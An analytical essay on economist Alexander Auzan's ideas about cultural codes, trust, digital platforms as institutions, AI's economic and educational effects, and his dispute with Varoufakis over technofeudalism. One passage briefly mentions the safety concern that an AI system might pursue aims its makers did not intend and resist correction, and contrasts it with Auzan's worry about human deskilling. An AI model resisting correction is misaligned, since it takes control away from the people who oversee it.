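Auzan uses "culture" to mean the values and behavioural attitudes that a society shares and that change slowly. He compares institutions to an iceberg, in which laws are the part above the water and culture is the part below, which determines whether the laws work. He calls sets of such values that affect the economy "cultural codes".

He takes most of his measurements from two sources. The World Values Survey, associated with Ronald Inglehart, covers people's attitudes to religion, family, politics and work in many countries. Geert Hofstede's questionnaires produce national scores for traits such as individualism, power distance (how far people accept unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance (how uncomfortable they are with the unfamiliar). Russia scores very high on the last two.

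A year after *National Values and Modernisation*, Auzan told Dubin what his team had found by combining these surveys with Maddison's figures. Some fifty or sixty countries had tried to catch up with the West over the previous half-century, and he counted five successes: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong. In all the modernised countries, older and newer, five indicators had changed in the same way. People became more secular, cared more about self-expression than survival, accepted less distance between themselves and those in power, grew more individualistic and planned further ahead. In Russia only individualism and self-expression had changed in this way. Auzan called the indicators symptoms, like a patient's rising temperature, because the data did not show that they caused growth.

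Auzan made bolder claims about what Russians are good at. Sociologists interviewed Russians working in innovative industries in St Petersburg, Germany and the United States, and found that they did well in small firms and badly in large corporations. They liked hard, unusual problems and despised standards. One American manager advised ordering a unique item from Russians, but ten identical ones from anyone else. Auzan used these findings to explain why the country could build spacecraft and nuclear power stations but never a competitive family car, and he recommended unique products and small production runs for the time being. He argued that Korea had also built on its own habits, by moving rice farmers, who were used to precise, repetitive work, onto assembly lines. Dubin asked whether a country that saw itself as a great power would settle for small production runs. Auzan answered that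 it could still be the best at something, and mentioned the sports cars made by Marussia, a Moscow firm that closed in 2014.

*Cultural Codes of the Economy* arranges other people's research into five "laws" about the values that go with wealth, national specialisation, the way culture and institutions change together, the effects of diversity, and trust. Trust matters most to Auzan because its economic effect has been quantified. Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc compared the descendants of immigrants to the United States with the countries their families had left, and estimated how much richer each country would be with the same level of trust as Sweden, where 63 percent of people say that most others can be trusted. They estimated that GDP per head would be 7 percent higher in Germany and 69 percent higher in Russia. Trust has this effect because, as in the rental market, people who distrust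 each other spend more on checks, guarantees and lawyers.

Auzan suspects that trust is low in Russia because the country has two cultures, one individualist and one collectivist. A 2024 survey for Sberbank, with 82,000 observations, and an earlier one at 26 universities both showed individualism rising sharply from the Urals to the Pacific. It is also high in the largest cities. He thinks the individualists make up about a quarter of the population and produce perhaps three quarters of GDP. They want free enterprise and democracy, while the collectivist majority wants social protection and a strong state. Auzan once explained Russia's form of government by a social contract, but here he explains it by culture. He argues that the two groups' demands cancel out and leave a country run by direct orders from the top.

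His remedy is a "3D culture", named after three Russian words beginning with D: a long view, trust in most people, and the ability to reach agreements. One of his own findings complicates this, because when his colleagues questioned the same students at nine universities over four years, the students' trust in others fell. In 2013 he hoped that universities would improve the country's values, but he now says that where institutions are poor, universities teach people to live with them.

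### Twenty-one interviews

The 2019 article *Социокультурные ограничения коммерциализации инноваций в России*, by Auzan, Alexei Komissarov and Asiya Bakhtigaraeva, is an example of his small-scale research on culture. It examines why Russia has good inventors but sells so few inventions. In the 2018 Global Innovation Index, Russia ranked 28th for creating knowledge, 51st for spreading it and 80th for the effect of knowledge on the economy.

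Between September 2015 and March 2016 the researchers held 21 in-depth interviews in five cities: seven with scientists and inventors, seven with business people, and seven with managers connected to Skolkovo, the state's innovation centre. The respondents described five obstacles. Scientists and business people wanted different things, since scientists, unlike investors, count a negative result as a result. The two groups also distrusted each other. Entrepreneurs expected the state to push their products through, and the public disliked new things. Many people also assumed that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which one respondent traced to the way people had grown rich in Russia, by dividing up existing assets.

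This is useful for generating ideas but can't show how much culture matters. The sample is tiny, there is no comparison group abroad, and the respondents gave their own explanations of why their field does badly. Some of the obstacles may not be cultural. For example, respondents said business distrusted the authorities because of all the permits it needed, which sounds like a problem with the rules.

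### Tambovtsev's objection

Vitaly Tambovtsev, who had worked with Auzan against red tape, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *The myth of the “Culture code” in economic research* (2015), he first objects that these studies measure culture by averaging individuals' answers to a questionnaire, which gives fragile results. Inglehart and his colleagues found in 25 countries that valuing achievement and thrift was associated with faster growth, but the result changed when others used different countries or periods. Another study used a different survey of values and found no effect on development once it accounted for the quality of formal institutions.

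He also objects that researchers treat a national average as a real thing that acts on people from outside. By the estimates he cites, country-specific culture explains only 2 to 4 percent of the variation in individual values, so predicting what a person or firm will do from a national score commits what statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Values are also a poor guide to behaviour, because rules and circumstances affect whether people act on them. He is particularly critical of the phrase "culture code", because it suggests something whole and unchangeable and so makes reform look pointless. As an example of its use, he cites a published conversation between Auzan and the film director Andrei Konchalovsky. He would rather study one custom at a time, such as the payment a South African groom's family makes to the bride's, and work out who gains and who loses by it.

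Auzan does not seem to have answered the criticism at length. The 2019 article cites a later paper by Tambovtsev as criticism of the approach, and its conclusion concedes that culture does not determine innovation and that political and economic conditions often matter far more and are easier to change. But it adds that if reformers ignore culture, their other measures may fail. The article compares culture to climate, which is never simply good or bad for an economy. A cold region, for example, is a poor place for some things but a good one for data centres.

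That answers the charge of fatalism, which never fitted Auzan well. His programme depends on changing values, and he had told Dubin that the typical traits of Russian innovators began to fade in those who graduated from foreign universities. The objection about measurement is harder to answer, as his consulting work shows. In 2012 his team advised the cargo airline Volga-Dnepr, which had staff in five countries, without doing any fieldwork. Using national scores, they recommended individual bonuses for Americans and Germans, team bonuses for Russians and Chinese, and fixed hours for the Chinese and Americans. This is the ecological fallacy almost exactly as Tambovtsev describes it. Three years later the team studied three Russian engineering plants directly and measured trust among the workers and between workers and managers. This led to recommendations they could not have drawn from national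 scores: fewer regulations at a plant near St Petersburg, where people were avoiding work for fear of making mistakes, and tighter control at another.

Trust is the most important case, since the 69 percent depends on it. Tambovtsev holds that generalised trust mainly reflects how well formal institutions work, so it cannot serve as a measure of culture. Auzan's best evidence on trust supports this view, because in his account the rules came before the values. A 2023 survey found that Russian entrepreneurs were one and a half times as likely as other citizens to trust people in general. Auzan explains that they learned to trust by doing business. In the 1990s they demanded full payment in advance, then 70 percent, then 50, and as their partners honoured the deals, their contracts grew simpler and their trust increased.

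## How Auzan came to speak on digital technology and AI

Russian entrepreneurs stopped demanding full payment in advance only after years of honoured deals. Digital platforms let strangers trust each other sooner. These online markets and services match users and govern their dealings through ratings, data and automatic rules, so a buyer can check a seller's record in seconds. Auzan analysed them in *Digital Economy as an Economy* (2019), an eight-page article in the faculty's journal, and much of what he has since said about AI builds on it.

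### Platforms as institutions

Auzan complains that most discussions of the digital economy are about technology. He says a society may reject a technology for a long time, and gives the example of the steam engine, which people invented several times over 2,000 years. Even an accepted technology has no economic effect until firms change how they do business. The entrepreneur Maksim Karpov gave a similar account at a lawyers' club where Auzan also spoke in June 2026. Karpov said AI was making him more effective, but he could not yet see this in his company's finances, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta in *В конце будет "цифра"?* (2026).

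Auzan expects the economic effect to come from a collapse in transaction costs. As evidence that this would be new, he cites John Wallis and Douglass North's work on the United States, where trade, banking, legal work and similar activities grew from about a quarter of national product in 1870 to more than half in 1970. Goods became cheaper to make, but a growing share of the economy was devoted to arranging exchanges. By 2026 he had generalized this into the claim that the first three industrial revolutions raised transaction costs and the fourth is cutting them. The American figures don't quite support this, because they measure total spending on transactions, which can also grow when each deal gets cheaper and people make many more of them.

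In Russia, Osipov, Yudina and Geliskhanov (2018) had called platforms institutions a year before Auzan, who cites them. He argues that platforms are institutions because they solve the problems institutions exist to solve: people know too little, and some cheat. The standard example is George Akerlof's market for used cars, which suffers from the same adverse selection that Auzan and Kurdin found among universities. Sellers traditionally respond with guarantees or insurance. On a platform, buyers and sellers rate each other, and a dishonest seller loses future customers. Platforms also monitor almost everything participants do, which makes it hard to benefit without contributing. The article does not discuss fake reviews, which allow cheating through the ratings themselves.

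Cheap supervision changes firms too. An owner can see the same data as a worker on the shop floor and have AI sort it, so managers can hide less from the owner. But Auzan sees a "hidden trap": when watching people becomes cheap, protecting property and people becomes expensive. One of his examples is the digital twin, a set of mathematical models that fully describes a product or process. Big carmakers already have digital twins of their next two or three generations of cars, so if a Chinese rival copies the current model, the carmaker can launch the next one in three or four months. But these twins are also far more valuable to thieves than pirated songs are.

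Consumers can likewise guard their personal data and pay more for goods and services, or give it up and become easy to manipulate. A seller who knows each customer could charge the rich more than the poor, which Auzan calls an old dream of business. He thinks politics could move towards digital totalitarianism, which he already saw taking shape in one large country, or towards a democracy in which citizens vote every day at almost no cost. He doubted that such a democracy would be harmless and mentioned the trouble over the Brexit referendum.

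The article ends with his older argument that Russians make unique things well but identical ones badly. Digital production can tailor goods to each buyer, so a small team with 3D printers could sell worldwide through a platform without first selling itself to a large company.

### Competitor or partner

The 2019 article also contains Auzan's early thoughts on AI. He expected new jobs to replace old ones, as they eventually had in the past, and thought people should instead discuss whether humanity itself would become superfluous or secondary. If AI takes over every task that has an algorithm, people may lose abilities they no longer use. In his view, whether AI is a competitor or a partner therefore depends on what people do with their own intelligence.

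Auzan borrows an example from Vyacheslav Dubynin, a biologist at MSU. Foxes are much cleverer than hares but have not wiped them out in millions of years, because a fox cannot calculate where a hare will run, and the hare doesn't know either. Auzan thinks people have a similar advantage, since they make many decisions by intuition, without an algorithm.

This is not enough to support his argument. Being unpredictable helps a hare escape but does not make it good at anything else, and a computer can make random moves too. Hares and foxes are also not partners. The article itself says that digital systems come to know active internet users well enough to make choices for them, which undermines the comparison. Intuition was not a secure human advantage in 2019 either. Three years earlier, the program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game in which experts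 rely heavily on intuition.

Auzan said that mathematics, in the sense of producing algorithms, would apparently also remain human. This expectation began to fail within three years. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, with 47 multiplications instead of the previous best of 49. A much bigger result came in October 2026 and concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables can all hold at once, when each condition can be satisfied in three ways. If a computer tries every combination, each extra variable doubles the work, and according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method could avoid exponential growth. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic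 (October 2026) posted its own refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input. People may still contribute a great deal to mathematics, but they are no longer the only ones who can produce algorithms.

Auzan's question about humanity becoming secondary resembles the worry about losing control over AI. Safety researchers usually mean by this that a system might pursue aims its makers did not intend and resist correction, while Auzan describes people who hand over one kind of thinking after another until they can no longer do it themselves. His remedy, better education, addresses this loss of ability but would not stop a system that ignored its instructions.

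### From the pandemic to technological institutions

During the pandemic, Auzan began to treat the spread of platforms as a political change. In *Global institutional consequences of coronavirus* (2021), he started from John Maynard Keynes's view that politics must combine efficiency, justice and freedom, which Auzan calls an "impossible trinity". He forecast that freedom would lose priority, while justice and an efficient state would gain it. He distinguished three political models by who owns personal data and how well citizens can make themselves heard. The first was digital totalitarianism, and the second was a social state committed to sustainable development. In the third, platform companies join citizens and the state in the social contract. He also argued that platforms were already displacing state institutions in supporting business deals, because people trusted the platforms.

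AI was still a minor part of this account in 2025, when Auzan told the programmers' conference JPoint that the main shift under way was the rise of platforms with ratings, and that governments and private capital would fight over them for decades. The summary of his talk has only one sentence on AI, which says that AI will most likely require the economy to be restructured.

Auzan said more about AI in July 2026, in an interview with the magazine Expert titled *Россия идет в авангарде институциональной революции* ("Russia Is in the Vanguard of the Institutional Revolution"). He still treated AI as an addition to a change that he said platforms had begun in 2020. He called platforms a new kind of institution. Before the digital age, he said, the threat of force, mainly by the state, upheld formal rules, and public opinion upheld informal ones. Digital systems uphold the rules of what he calls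 technological institutions. A taxi platform, for instance, can stop sending passengers to a driver with poor ratings without going to court or appealing to the driver's conscience. Smart contracts, which he had mentioned in 2019, go further because they carry out an agreement automatically and need no arbiter.

Whether this is a third kind of institution depends on how formal institutions are defined. In 2013 Auzan called an institution formal if it had a specialised guarantor. By that test, a platform is a formal institution with a private guarantor, much like a stock exchange that expels members for breaking its rules. It is a separate kind only by his 2026 account, in which formal rules must rest on force. Ratings are also close to public opinion, since they combine many customers' views. The scale is new, though, because no stock exchange or guild could watch every transaction so cheaply.

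Auzan expects AI to cause a crisis. He told Expert that in earlier industrial revolutions, a new technology first broke up the old structure and pushed people out of their usual lives. He said this acute period lasted 10 to 15 years, after which people and institutions changed and the economy drew people back in. But the economic historian Robert Allen found that British wages hardly grew between about 1790 and 1840, although output per worker rose. Auzan's figure also looks optimistic if people's values have to change before the crisis ends, because he himself estimates that cultural change can take up to 40 years.

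### What schools should teach

At a meeting in June 2026, Auzan said that the traditional system of textbooks, tests and exams would "burn" in about five years as people adopted AI, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. He said society could then keep inventing new checks on students, return to the ancient model of philosophers strolling with their pupils, or concentrate on subjects that are still difficult for AI. Yulia Gorbunova, the rector of the technical university Skoltech, suggested a less drastic change at the same meeting. She said AI already replaces teachers fairly well in supplying information, so it could free them for more creative work with students.

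Auzan prefers to concentrate on what people do better than AI. He told Expert that he and his MSU colleagues, including psychologists and biologists, want to balance AI with "strong" natural intelligence. He thinks schools should stop training abilities that AI performs better and develop intuition, empathy and imagination instead. They should still teach mathematics, but in a way that shows students the point of it. In 2019 he called the human abilities "right-hemisphere" ones, but by 2026 he was saying that people used to call them that. Neuroscientists reject the idea that creativity belongs to one side of the brain.

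His plan makes sense as long as the list of human strengths stays the same, but he has already had trouble with algorithms. A student who starts school now will finish in about eleven years, long after the five years he gives the present system. Schools have better reasons to teach empathy and understanding than the hope that machines will stay bad at them. People need empathy to live together, and someone who understands mathematics can judge an AI's answer.

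On 21 October 2026 the news agency Nakanune.RU reported a more alarming claim by Auzan, that today's 15-year-olds have the mental development of former 13-year-olds. It is unclear what data he had in mind, but it may have been PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. In September the radio station Business FM had reported lower PISA results almost everywhere, though China still did well, and blamed smartphones and AI. The OECD, which runs PISA, has treated about 20 points as roughly a year of schooling, so a large enough fall could be described as a two-year lag in school skills, but these are not the same as mental development. Average scores in the OECD countries had also fallen sharply in the 2022 round, before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot be the whole cause.

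MSU's rector, Viktor Sadovnichy, was more careful. He warned that constant use of AI for schoolwork could weaken pupils' ability to think for themselves, Regions.ru reported on 1 October. Auzan's claim that a whole generation had already fallen two years behind needs evidence.

### The dispute with Varoufakis

Auzan's case is stronger when he talks about markets, where his main opponent is Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister. WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024) summarizes Varoufakis's argument that the tech giants have overthrown capitalism. "Enter Amazon and you have exited capitalism," Varoufakis (2023) writes in *The big idea*, because he does not consider it a market despite the buying and selling there. In a passage that circulated on the nettime mailing list, preserved in Stalder (2022), *Yanis Varoufakis*, he says an algorithm that belongs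 to a handful of people determines what is on sale, who sees it and how much rent the owner takes from "vassal-capitalists". These are sellers who own their businesses but have to pay for access to customers, much as a vassal held land from a lord. Ordinary users resemble serfs because they supply the platform with data for free. Luke Munn, a participant in the nettime discussion, objected that no single algorithm runs Amazon or Facebook, but the argument about rent would still hold if there were hundreds of algorithms.

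Auzan says he has debated this with Varoufakis. He told the lawyers' club that feudalism implies violence, and that nobody stops a "digital peasant" from changing platforms or even going offline. Sellers can also use their own website or a channel in a messaging app, he told Expert. He thinks capitalism is getting stronger. He says machines turned the workshop into the factory and subordinated labour to capital, but people kept trading by hand until platforms turned the market into a machine too. The argument draws a good deal on Marx, whose economics he had studied and taught.

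His answer is a good objection to the word "feudalism", since a serf who left could be brought back by force, but a weaker one to the claim about rent. Buyers can leave a platform much more easily than sellers, who lose the ratings and reviews that made strangers trust their shops. Institutional economists call investments that lose much of their value outside one relationship specific assets, and Oliver Williamson showed that they let the other side demand better terms. By Auzan's own account, ratings are what makes platforms work, so the better they work, the more a seller loses by leaving.

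He accepts part of this. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he compares the big platforms to oil and metals companies that live off rent, and acknowledges that they sometimes abuse their market power. It remains disputed whether so much rent makes a new economic system, since capitalism has included many landlords and monopolists before. In Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025), Evgeny Morozov and Cédric Durand discuss whether the political influence of companies such as Amazon, Meta and OpenAI amounts to technofeudalism. Auzan thinks governments are right to worry about the digital giants, because whoever changes the rules of social life also ends up determining politics.

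He also expects today's marketplaces to lose their leading position within five years, which is hard to reconcile with his 2025 forecast of decades of struggle over platforms. He says AI assistants will search, negotiate and buy for people, and that the key question will be who owns the data. Sellers might then depend less on any one marketplace, because an assistant can compare offers from many sites. But users might depend more on whoever runs the assistant, who would know more about them than any shop does.

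Auzan does not think any of the big powers has a good policy on data. China's nationalisation of data seems to him like digital totalitarianism, while American deregulation needs strong competition. He says the European Union's protection of the public interest has blocked it from developing its own AI, but this is an exaggeration, since the French company Mistral builds its own models. He recommends helping new companies enter the market.

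### Sberbank, Yandex and the vanguard

Auzan advises companies that new entrants would have to compete with. In 2025 JPoint listed him as a member of the supervisory board of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and as chairman of the advisory board of Yandex, the search and taxi company, but gave no start date for either post. Both companies build AI models. In the Expert interview he praised Yandex's taxi service as globally competitive and Russia's electronic banking as advanced, and cited the two companies' AI models among Russia's achievements. The magazine's introduction to the interview mentions only his university post.

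The posts give Auzan inside knowledge of how such companies work, but also a reason to think well of both, which readers should know about. They do not show that either company shaped his views, and some of what he says is against the companies' interests, including his criticism of platforms' market power and his call for new competitors. The conflict of interest matters most when he praises the companies' achievements, because he is partly judging organisations he belongs to.

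Auzan argues that Russia is in the vanguard with the United States and China because the first digital ecosystems, families of linked services run by one company, appeared in these three countries. His examples include online banking, the growth of marketplaces, and car-sharing in Moscow, which he considers far better developed than in other big cities. These examples are reasonable evidence that Russians adopted platforms early and on a large scale. But they are hard to reconcile with his view that Russians struggle with standard products, since a banking app has to work the same way for millions of people.

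Russia's lead in taxis and banking is much weaker evidence of a lead in AI. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models with downloadable weights came from China. Auzan told Expert only that Russia has its own models, which is also true of many countries that nobody would place in the vanguard. His claim is defensible as a claim about institutions. But he also says that AI is now changing those institutions, and a lead in taxis and banking does not guarantee one in the technology that may replace the marketplaces.
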